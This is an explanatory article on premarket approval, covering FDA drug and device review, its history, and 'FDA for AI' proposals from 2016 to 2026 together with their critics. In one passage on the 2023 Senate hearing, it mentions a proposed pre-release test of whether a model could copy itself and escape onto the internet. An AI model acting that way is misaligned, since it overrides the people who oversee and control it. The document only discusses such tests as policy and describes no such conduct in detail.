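# Premarket approval for AI: the "FDA for AI" proposals and their critics

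## What premarket approval is and how the FDA does it

Premarket approval is a rule that forbids a maker to sell or release a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it and approved it. The burden of proof is on the maker, which cannot sell the product while it waits for a decision. Companies can sell most other goods, such as toasters or software, without asking anyone, and the authorities step in afterwards if a product hurts people. The United States requires premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new medicines and high-risk medical devices. Since 2016, scholars, scientists, company executives and legislators have proposed something similar for powerful algorithms and AI models, often under the label "an FDA for AI".

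### How a drug reaches the market

Under the basic rule in the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval for it is in effect. The rest of the process exists to produce the evidence on which the FDA bases that approval.

A company with a promising molecule first tests it in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving the drug to people, it must file an Investigational New Drug application with the FDA. The agency's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, lists what the application includes: animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, plans for the proposed studies, any earlier results in humans, and details of the researchers who will run the trials. By law, the trial can begin after 30 days without explicit approval unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". The agency can also impose a hold later if the trial exposes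 participants to unreasonable risk. Holds are rare, and the FDA more often sends comments on how to improve the study.

Trials in people then run through three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, over several months to learn what dose the body can tolerate and what the immediate side effects are. Phase 2 gives it to up to several hundred people with the disease, for several months to two years. These trials are too small to establish a benefit, but they add safety data and help researchers design Phase 3. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and tests whether the drug helps a specific group of them. It also supplies most of the safety data, since smaller and shorter studies tend to miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs get from Phase 1 to Phase 2, about 33% of those go on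 to Phase 3, and 25 to 30% of those get past Phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

The results a trial must show depend on the disease. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes how companies and FDA staff agree on "end points", the outcomes that will count as success. When an outcome such as lasting remission would take too long to observe, a trial can use a surrogate end point, such as a shrinking tumour. Companies also have a legal right to meet with the FDA and agree in writing on the design and size of their main trials. Once testing has started, the FDA can depart from that agreement only if the company consents or a substantial scientific problem emerges.

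The company then files a new drug application with full reports of the studies, the drug's composition, a description of how and where the company makes it, the proposed label, and samples if the FDA requests them. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA has 180 days, or longer if both sides agree, to approve it or offer the company a hearing on whether the application qualifies for approval. The burden of proof is on the company. The FDA must refuse approval if the tests fail to show that the drug is safe, or if it has too little information to tell, even if it has not found that the drug is dangerous.

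The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies, including trials in people, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA long interpreted this as requiring two successful trials. Prasad and Makary (2026) explain the arithmetic behind this practice in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. A single trial of an ineffective drug will favour it by chance 250 times in 10,000, while two trials will both do so about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625).

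In that article, Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, then the head of its biologics centre, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. Confirmatory evidence can come from animal models, related drugs or knowledge of how the drug works in the body. They argued that modern biology provides much of the assurance that a second trial used to give, and that skipping that trial would save perhaps $30 million to $150 million. They kept the right to ask for two trials where the case was weaker. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the change. Congress did not have to act, because the statute has allowed the single-trial route since 1997. Much of what approval requires is therefore agency practice, which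 the FDA's leaders can tighten or relax.

If the FDA refuses to approve a drug, the company can challenge the decision in a federal court of appeals within 60 days. The court accepts the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The drug stays off the market during the appeal unless the court orders otherwise.

### What an approval covers, and what happens afterwards

The FDA approves a drug only for its intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers it, because the statute ties both safety and effectiveness to the conditions of use in the proposed label. Knowing the use lets the agency weigh benefits against risks. Side effects that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a drug for a fatal cancer. Doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for another purpose, which is called off-label use, but the FDA has not reviewed the evidence for that use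 and the maker generally may not promote the drug for it. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Tutt borrowed the phrase "intended use" when he proposed that an agency approve certain algorithms only after someone had shown them to be safe and effective for that use. His proposal also required satisfactory measures against harmful misuse.

Even a large Phase 3 trial covers only a few thousand people, so the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after they go on sale. It collects reports of harm from doctors, insurers and manufacturers, searches electronic health records for patterns, and often requires further studies, known as Phase 4 trials. It can ask for new warnings on the label or withdraw an approval after notice and a hearing. If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend its approval immediately, but may not delegate that power.

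The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power over a company drops sharply once a drug is on sale, because the company no longer needs anything from the agency for that product. A study cited in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) supports this. It looked at drugs the FDA approved in 2008 and found that five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

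### Lighter and heavier routes for devices

The FDA sorts medical devices, from tongue depressors to pacemakers, into three classes by risk. Many of the simplest reach the market without review. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker files a 510(k), named after a section of the 1938 Act, arguing that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device, which is a weaker term than "approves". The comparison often involves no clinical trial.

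A device with nothing comparable on the market goes into class III, the highest-risk class, by default. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can request a De Novo classification instead. The FDA then reviews the device on its own evidence, puts it in a lower class and sets conditions for it. Later makers can use it as the comparison in their own 510(k) filings. The full procedure, officially called premarket approval, is for class III devices such as replacement heart valves. It requires valid scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

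All of these routes make the manufacturer wait for the FDA's decision, and some AI products already go through them because their makers sell them as medical devices. But the routes differ greatly in cost and in the proof they require, so a proposal to copy "the FDA" could mean a light comparison with an earlier product or years of clinical trials.

### How disasters built the system

The American government regulated drugs for three decades before it could stop one from going on sale. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 prohibited interstate trade in drugs with misleading labels, and according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*, a 1912 amendment extended the ban to false claims of healing. A seller who avoided both offences could market almost anything. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's own history, describes an exhibit that officials made in the 1930s to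 show the gaps in the law. It included two legal products, a radium tonic called Radithor that slowly killed its users and a worthless diabetes cure called Banbar.

A bill to replace the 1906 Act sat in Congress for five years. Then, in 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and 633 shipments went out. No law required a toxicity test and nobody ran one, although a few simple animal experiments would have shown that the mixture was deadly. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy,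 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children.

The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the bottles, and they recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. The agency's only legal basis for seizing the drug was that the firm had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. Ballentine notes that if the product had been labeled a "solution", the company would have broken no law and the FDA could not have seized the stock.

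In 1938, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The agency's history calls this premarket approval, but the rule was weaker than today's. An application took effect automatically unless the FDA issued an order against it, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger* (1973).

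Thalidomide exposed the danger of letting drugs go to market by default. In 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States as a sedative, and the FDA assigned the application to a newly hired reviewer, Frances Kelsey. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a drug went to market automatically if 60 days passed without a decision, and Kelsey recalled that this had happened at least once. She found the company's evidence poor because it included too few reports from physicians, and most of those were testimonials instead of sound studies. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes how she declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock. While the company pressed her for approval, it emerged that thalidomide had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies abroad.

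The near miss led Congress to pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. *Part III* of the FDA's history of the agency lists the main changes: proof of effectiveness as well as safety, tighter control over trials, and informed consent from the patients in them. Until then, as *Orphans in the Market* points out, a company could freely give experimental drugs to qualified investigators as long as it labelled them as experimental. The amendments also required the FDA to approve a drug before it could go on sale, whereas previously a drug could be sold if the reviewer ran out of time.

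Congress treated existing applications for medicines already on sale as approved, but gave manufacturers at least two years to provide substantial evidence that their products worked. In a 1973 case, the maker of citrus-extract pills and syrups recommended for complaints from bleeding to ulcerative colitis had submitted no controlled studies and claimed an exemption for older drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim because only drugs that had never come under the 1938 rules were exempt from the new test.

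### What makes approval workable

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written at length about the FDA, and Carson Ezell, both of Harvard, have tried to separate the essential features of this process from those specific to medicine. They call the essential part approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a firm to test before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step, in whole or in part. A duty to test and publish doesn't meet the definition if nobody can then block the step, and neither does a permit that doesn't depend on tests.

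Carpenter and Ezell argue that required testing and the regulator's power to reject a product strengthen each other. Regulators can dictate how firms run trials because they need particular results to decide, and firms comply because the decision matters to them. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than firms would set for themselves, so firms also test more than they otherwise would, and those experiments cost far more than the agency's review. Reputation also gives a drug company reason to behave well, even after its current drug is approved, because it earns most from its newest products and will apply again.

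This works for medicines, on their account, because several conditions hold:

1. There is an identifiable product. The FDA regulates a molecule, more than a firm, and legal categories such as "new molecular entity" help to fix where one product ends and the next begins.
2. The firms are identifiable too. Drug development is expensive, and a company that wants a patent has to come forward and claim it.
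3. Tests can find and measure the risks. Researchers know most of what can go wrong with a drug, liver damage for instance, and have statistical methods for estimating how often it will.
4. Regulators can see that testing is taking place. Companies register experimental drugs with the FDA, and trials involve hospitals, funding agencies and outside statisticians.
5. Development and sale are hard to hide. Insurers pay for listed products from recognised providers, so an unapproved drug struggles to find a market, though dietary supplements and home-grown cannabis show that some activity escapes.
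6. The industry and the institutions around it help. The number of firms is manageable, and doctors and other professionals bring standards of their own.

The last condition is the least certain. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works better where a few large firms dominate an industry, but they say nobody has proved it. They also decline to judge whether the FDA's system is the best one even for medicines. They stress that regulation itself partly creates several of the conditions. For example, the FDA can see trials of new drugs in large part because the law makes companies register them. A technology that fails one of these conditions today might therefore meet it later, if legislators or the industry built what was missing.

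Anyone designing such a regime for AI has to decide what needs approval, when, on what evidence and who decides, and each choice raises the question of whether AI meets these conditions. Some terms need defining first. An AI model is a program that developers train on data, and what it learns is stored in a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task and has no single stated use, unlike a program built to read chest X-rays. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Carpenter and Ezell add that such models are costly to develop, open to misuse and capable of causing harm across whole systems. Laws often define frontier models by the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure than ability or danger. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their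 own machines and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

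## Who has proposed it for AI, from 2016 to 2026

Lawyers first proposed an FDA for software, with driverless cars and hiring programs in mind. Computer scientists later applied the idea to social media feeds. Since 2023 the discussion has mostly been about general-purpose models, and White House officials and the companies that build the models have joined it. All of these groups have invoked the FDA or something like it, but they have disagreed about what an agency should review and what it could refuse.

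### Tutt's agency for algorithms

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, circulated "An FDA for Algorithms" as a working paper in 2016 and published it in 2017. Others had already proposed applying the FDA model, or part of it, to new industries. In 2013 Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed that an agency approve new financial products before anyone could sell them. Ryan Calo argued in 2014 for a Federal Robotics Commission, partly because the people making rules for drones and for driverless cars were not learning from each other. In 2016 Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe, with certification optional. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability, while makers of uncertified ones would be liable for any harm their systems caused, even if they were not at fault.

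Tutt took from Posner and Weyl the idea that a safety agency is most useful when it takes expertise to understand how a product fails, news of defects arrives late and unclear, and a failure can do great damage. He thought that machine-learning algorithms, which programmers train on data instead of writing out every instruction, met all three conditions. He disagreed with Calo about what should be regulated, because he thought the algorithms inside robots were what made them new.

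Tutt's main example of the problem is Watson, the IBM system that beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Under the category "U.S. Cities", Watson answered a question about Chicago's airports with "Toronto". Its engineers could offer several explanations, such as that Watson had learned to give little weight to category names, or that there are American towns called Toronto. But they did not know which was right and had no ready way to teach Watson to avoid the mistake. Tutt distinguishes predictability, or how hard it is to foresee an algorithm's output, from explainability, or how hard it is to account for the output afterwards. Watson's answer was hard both to foresee and to explain. The mistake was funny on a quiz show, but Tutt expected similar algorithms to drive cars, assist in surgery and run power grids.

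The usual American remedy for a harmful product is a tort lawsuit. The injured person typically has to show that the product was defective or that someone was careless, and that this caused the injury. Tutt argues that algorithms make each of these harder to prove.

Responsibility is hard to measure because courts have a workable idea of what a careless person does but no equivalent for an algorithm. A driverless car might deliberately cause a collision to avoid a worse one, and it may be unclear whether the design failed or worked as it should. Harm is hard to trace. If a hiring program turns away too many women, the cause could be a programmer's typo, biased training data, discrimination in society that the data reflect, or chance. Even when the cause is known, blame is hard to assign to a person. One company may give away code that others modify for uses it never imagined, another may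 sell only the training data, and a third may sell a service in which a human signs off on each of the algorithm's decisions.

Tutt thinks criminal law will do no better. He adds that some algorithms may do small harms that build up over years, and others may fail rarely but disastrously. In both cases, lawsuits and loss of reputation would correct the maker's behaviour too slowly.

These arguments are not equally strong. A legislature can solve much of the measurement problem by making companies liable without fault, as Scherer proposed for uncertified systems. Tutt's own agency would also face the tracing problem, because its reviewers, like a judge, could not read the reasons for a decision out of a trained algorithm. The agency's advantage is that it can require the maker to run the hiring program on thousands of applications and count the results, without anyone having to explain individual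 decisions. Tutt compares algorithms with medicines on this basis, since companies also discover the effects of medicines by trial. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease, and Rogaine, the hair-loss treatment, began as a blood-pressure drug called Loniten.

### What the agency would do

Tutt did not want the agency to review all software. He sketched a scale that would let most algorithms escape federal scrutiny altogether:

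| Type | Tutt's nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows a fixed set of instructions |
| 1 | Grey box | Does not follow fixed instructions, but people can easily predict and explain how it behaves |
| 2 | Black box | Behaves in ways that are difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, which Tutt equates with reaching or exceeding human intelligence |
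| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself repeatedly |

The scale ranks algorithms by how hard they are to understand, which is only loosely related to how much harm they can do. A simple program that sets a radiation dose can kill, even though it is easier to understand than some film recommenders. Tutt allows for this by limiting the agency's review to types that are dangerous as well as opaque and complex. The upper end of the scale is outdated, because it would class some of today's chatbots as "sentient" for passing a Turing test. That test checks whether a machine's conversation can be mistaken for a person's, and it cannot show that a machine feels anything.

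The agency could play three roles, from mildest to most coercive. As a standards body, it would classify algorithms, publish guidance on design and testing, and suggest how to divide liability among coders, distributors and users. One of his sample standards would require 95% statistical confidence that a hiring program does not underrepresent any legally protected group by more than 20% among the applicants it favours.

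As what he calls a "soft-touch" regulator, the agency would mostly require disclosure. A company might have an outside body certify its code or training data, which would keep them secret from competitors. It might instead publish a plain description of how its algorithm works and what errors to expect, much as listed companies describe their risks to investors. In some cases the agency could force a company to reveal technical details that state law protects as trade secrets.

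The third role is premarket approval, which Tutt reserves for certain algorithms in certain applications. The agency would work with the applicant on studies to show that the algorithm met a performance standard, for example that a driverless car was as safe as an ordinary one. It could also approve an algorithm with conditions, such as limiting a cruise-control system to highways. Tutt says off-label use could then bring legal penalties, which is stricter than the rule for medicines.

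Tutt also argued against giving the job to the agencies that already oversee cars, aircraft and finance, because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and two agencies could then regulate it differently. He also drew on Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, whose work made the case for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They found that before the bureau existed, the agencies with power over lenders had little interest in protecting consumers, while the agency that did want to protect them lacked the power to do so. Tutt expected the same problem with algorithms, since each safety agency would have authority over only a small share of them and too little expertise or motivation to regulate that share well. He conceded that industry might capture a single powerful agency, but thought that having several was more likely to result in incoherence and inaction.

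### Does the FDA's history justify acting early?

Tutt anticipated the objection that 2016 was too soon to create an agency. He replied that algorithms were improving so quickly that there might be hardly any time between too soon and too late. But he put more weight on the history of drug regulation. Congress strengthened the FDA after the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 and again after thalidomide, and each time the public's wish to prevent another disaster overcame resistance to regulation. He argued that because complex algorithms resemble complex drugs, they will probably lead to the same sequence of crisis and response, and that it would be better to create the agency before the first crisis.

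This is plausible as a prediction about politics, but it does not by itself show that acting early is right. The sequence explains how the FDA got its powers, but whether they were worth having depends on how much harm they prevented and how many useful drugs they delayed. Tutt estimates neither. He also draws on only one industry, where disasters did happen. A fair test would include technologies that people feared but that proved mostly harmless without an approval agency.

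Legislators also learn from disasters what to require. After the 1937 disaster, it was obvious that a company should check whether a medicine is poisonous. Nobody in 2016 could have written an equally specific test for algorithms in general, and an agency created before any disaster might spend years collecting evidence about the wrong danger.

The details of the two cases support Tutt's argument more than the overall pattern does. By 1937 the FDA knew that diethylene glycol was poisonous and Congress had a reform bill before it, so legislators had enough information to act before the deaths. The thalidomide case also shows that a broad power to demand evidence can catch a danger that legislators did not foresee. The 1938 law did not mention birth defects, but its general duty to submit evidence of safety gave Frances Kelsey grounds to hold the drug back until the harm became known.

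But the delay in approving thalidomide protected Americans because the drug was already on sale in other countries, and the evidence came from children harmed there. If a company planned to release an AI model everywhere on the same day, delaying it would produce no such evidence, and the agency would have to rely on tests.

The case for acting early also depends on how bad the first accident could be. The United States could absorb the sulfanilamide disaster and then legislate. Waiting for a disaster before legislating would do much more harm if the first serious AI failure took down a power grid, or worse. The history gives good support for creating a general power to demand evidence before a disaster, but little for fixing in advance what that evidence should be.

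### Drug trials for social media

Two years after Tutt's article, Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote about the algorithms that choose what people see online, in Wired's *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019). These algorithms learn from each click what a user is likely to click next. The three argued that the designers had assumed people's tastes are fixed. But an algorithm can also get more clicks by making a user's tastes more extreme and uniform, which makes them easier to predict. In their view, the side effect was an unintended loss of civility and trust across whole societies.

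They complained that software companies test only whether new code runs as expected and whether it breaks the rest of the system. They compared this to checking a drug for contaminants without testing what its active ingredient does. In their proposal, a company would first simulate an algorithm's effects on society, using computer models similar to those that researchers use for epidemics and food crises. It would then try the algorithm on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. The oversight body would have the authority of a government agency and employ psychologists and sociologists as well as programmers. It would need clear criteria for which code to review and how closely, just as the FDA treats medicines more strictly than nutritional supplements.

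The stepwise release is the most practical part of this proposal, and many later proposals include some version of it. The middle step is the weak point. A few thousand people in a drug trial can represent millions because one patient's pill does not affect the next patient. But users of a social network influence each other, so a feed that slowly divides a country might look harmless in a group of a thousand. Approval would then depend heavily on the simulations, and nobody has a model of society as reliable as a clinical trial.

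### The Senate hearing of May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 16 May 2023, a Senate subcommittee asked three witnesses whether AI companies should need a licence. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows that the witnesses wanted different things, although news coverage and later debate have often treated the hearing as the moment when the industry asked for an FDA.

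Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. He said the easiest way to set the threshold was by the amount of computation used in training, and that it could change as algorithms became more efficient. He would have preferred to base it on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help to create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects would stay below the threshold and face lighter rules.

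He also said he did not want the scheme to cover the models then available. When Senator Mazie Hirono pressed him, he said that licensing was for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. His written request was looser still. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold. Registration is a weaker requirement because an agency that only registers models need not have any power to refuse them.

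Marcus was the one who named the FDA. His first proposal was a safety review before wide deployment. If a company is going to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." The developer would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them.

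For Marcus, the need for review depended mainly on the number of users. He thought a company might release a system to one million or ten million people and find the problems there, and he did not want to stop research. But he judged at least one program by what it could do, regardless of how many people used it. He said that AutoGPT, a free program that let a language model act on the internet and write code, frightened him, and that an external agency should ask for reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such a program.

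Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, called for "precision regulation", which means rules for particular uses of AI. She said that regulating the technology itself would be a "serious error" because it would hold back harmless uses along with dangerous ones. She compared AI to a wrench, which can help to assemble a desk or an aeroplane. Desks and aeroplanes have different rules because people use them differently, and those rules don't depend on the wrench. She argued that a chatbot that recommends restaurants should face lighter rules than a system that helps to decide who gets a loan. For high-risk uses, companies would test for bias and other effects on the public, and attest that they had done so.

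She did not want a new agency either. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether there should be one, she answered "I don't think so", though she allowed that some AI tools might need a licence and later said she could imagine a need for a specialised body. In her *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), she proposed that existing agencies with technical expertise enforce the rules, and that the government look for harms that none of them had the power to address. Montgomery (2023) repeated the point in an opinion piece for The Hill, arguing that Congress should invest in existing agencies and "not create something new from scratch". Tutt had rejected this arrangement, and at the hearing Senator Chris Coons raised a similar doubt, saying that the existing bodies lacked both money and legal powers.

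Suppose a large laboratory trains a very capable model and offers it to a million people, and a small company then uses the model to build a program that screens job applicants. Under Altman's plan, the laboratory would need a licence, and the small company would probably need nothing. Under the user-count version of Marcus's plan, the laboratory could release the model but would have to make its safety case before expanding to 100 million users. Under Montgomery's plan, the laboratory would have to disclose information about its model and data, but the main burden would fall on the small company, which would have to test its program for bias. Only Altman and Marcus proposed letting a regulator block a release, since Montgomery's impact assessments would not require anyone's approval.

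Hirono raised the main difficulty with regulating uses when she asked Montgomery how a rule would tell them apart, since the same AI tool that writes a joke can produce material for election fraud. The wrench comparison works because the wrench affects passengers through an aircraft manufacturer, which the government can hold to account. When a model gives an anonymous user instructions for making a pathogen, no company has chosen that use, and a law against it will not deter someone who already intends mass murder. For loans, hiring and policing, where an identifiable organisation uses the system, Montgomery's approach is easier to apply than a licence for the underlying model and addresses the harm more directly.

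Senator Josh Hawley doubted that an agency would work, because in his experience regulators end up controlled by the industries they oversee. He suggested letting harmed people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for example on mass-produced misinformation. He did not want to rule out lawsuits, and he also listed regulatory capture among the dangers of an agency.

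Nobody at the hearing explained how a licence would work in practice. In Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski said of Altman's plan, "I'm a little perplexed by what he's proposing." She objected that it did not fit existing laws. The article added that the technology was changing fast enough to make a badly designed scheme a serious risk.

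### From the hearing to the White House

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. In a passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces, they noted that licences are common in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and cited a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson opposed licensing and an "FDA for algorithms", calling them a recipe for technological stagnation that would make the United States lose its lead.

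In December 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Safe before sale* by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. They applied the FDA's methods to foundation models, large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They were impressed that the FDA's oversight runs "from pre-design through to post-market monitoring", with the approval decision as one checkpoint among several. Oversight throughout a product's life suits foundation models because developers can find dangerous abilities during training and users can find others months after release.

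The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is generally critical of the technology industry, was more ambivalent in 2024. It saw the appeal of making companies prove that their systems work and are safe before they reach the public. But it warned that approval could turn into "check-box certification", draw attention away from laws that agencies can already enforce, and give companies a chance to capture the regulator. It therefore used the FDA mainly to work out which powers an AI regulator would need, and left open whether a new agency should hold them.

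In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a possible executive order requiring advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, and he compared this to the FDA's review of drugs. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reports the remark in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. The immediate cause was concern about how well systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later appeared to soften the position, saying that the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers and that it aimed to support innovation.

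Castro took the two statements as a warning that technical decisions would become political once companies needed permission to release models. He also rejected the comparison with medicines, because he sees AI models as information products, closer to software or publishing, for which the United States has long refused to require government approval. That description fits a chatbot's essay better than a program that breaks into computers, and concern about computer security had prompted the proposal.

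Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers aviation to medicine as the model for regulating AI. That model would still give the regulator a veto, since the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Approval could also be slow. Castro puts the agency's safety reviews of new aircraft at five to nine years. The evidence required might differ, because aircraft makers satisfy detailed engineering requirements and flight tests, whereas a drug company has to run trials on large numbers of patients. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, also called for approval before release.

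The danger that approval is supposed to prevent has changed over these ten years. Tutt was mostly worried about algorithms that fail at their job, such as a car that doesn't brake or a hiring program that discriminates. He foresaw that one algorithm might serve several industries, and used this as a reason for having a single agency, but he still wanted proof that each product was "safe and effective" for its intended use. Altman's examples in 2023 and the fears about Mythos in 2026 concern models that may work very well for a user who wants to build a weapon or break into a network. Hassett's phrase was only "proven safe", with no mention of an intended use.

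## How to tell whether a bill creates an approval requirement

Since 2023, American politicians and one AI company have proposed licensing, testing or blocking AI models, and short descriptions of these proposals can be misleading. In 2025, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* accurately reported that a Senate bill would force developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before selling them. But under that bill, a model could do badly on every test and still go on sale. Five questions help show what a proposal would do.

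1. What triggers it? An approval rule applies to a routine event, such as the sale of any new drug. If the trigger is an emergency, most products will reach the market without any official making a decision about them.
2. Does someone have to test the product, and do the results affect what happens next? Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation requires both.
3. Who bears the burden of proof? This settles the matter when the evidence is inconclusive. With new drugs, the doubt counts against the company.
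4. What happens if the regulator says nothing? Under the 1938 drug law, a drug could go on sale if the FDA stayed silent. Since 1962, the company has had to wait for a yes.
5. Can the regulator refuse release on its own authority, or must it go to court? If it must go to court, the judge makes the decision and the agency is only one of the parties.

The fourth question is the quickest way to recognise premarket approval. If a rule lets a company release its product without a response from the regulator, it is not premarket approval, even if its sponsors call it a licence.

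### Seven American proposals

The oldest of the seven is a one-page framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023. They were the chairman and senior Republican of the subcommittee that had questioned Altman and Marcus that May. Two years later they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938). In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised. The MONITOR Act comes from Senator Adam Schiff, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Anthropic wrote the remaining text and circulated it confidentially to lawmakers before Politico published it in October 2026.

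The table also includes the FDA's rule for new drugs, for comparison. The entries for MONITOR, SAFE AI and the revised FRONTIER Act are based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A dash marks a point that its comparison leaves open.

| Text | Trigger | Who tests | Who must prove what | If the regulator says nothing | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rule for new drugs | Sale of a new drug | The company | The company: that the drug is safe and effective | The drug stays off the market | The FDA |
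| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Developing an advanced general-purpose model, or a model for high-risk uses | The developer | The developer: that it runs the required safety programmes (implied) | No licence (implied) | An independent oversight body (implied) |
| S.2938, 2025 | Release of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The Department of Energy | Nobody, since there is no standard to pass | Release is legal once the developer has taken part in testing | Nobody |
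| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Reporting duties: training above 10²⁶ operations. Blocking: an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer, plus a licensed outside assessor for the largest companies | The Commerce Secretary: that the risk exists | Release goes ahead | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | — | Outside assessors | — | — | The government |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Release of an advanced model | Outside assessors | — | No release (implied) | The government |
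| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Use of a frontier model inside the company, or release | Government evaluators inside the company | — | — | The Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Blocking: an imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Outside evaluators, whom the developer may pay | The Commerce Department: its case for blocking the model | Release goes ahead | A federal court |

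None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Legisletter's page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows that S.2938 went to the Senate commerce committee the day it was introduced, with no action since. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives the July FRONTIER Act's number as H.R. 9925, and *Congress moves at tech pace* lists four cosponsors from both parties besides Obernolte and Trahan. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

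Trahan's revision does not have Obernolte's formal support. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three newest texts with a Republican backer, Maloy, but it is still a discussion draft. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It has very little time to pass, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

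### Testing without a verdict

The 2023 framework came closest to what Altman had asked for. It would require companies to get a licence from an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. Signing the framework was a change of position for Hawley, who had told the May hearing that he doubted an agency would work.

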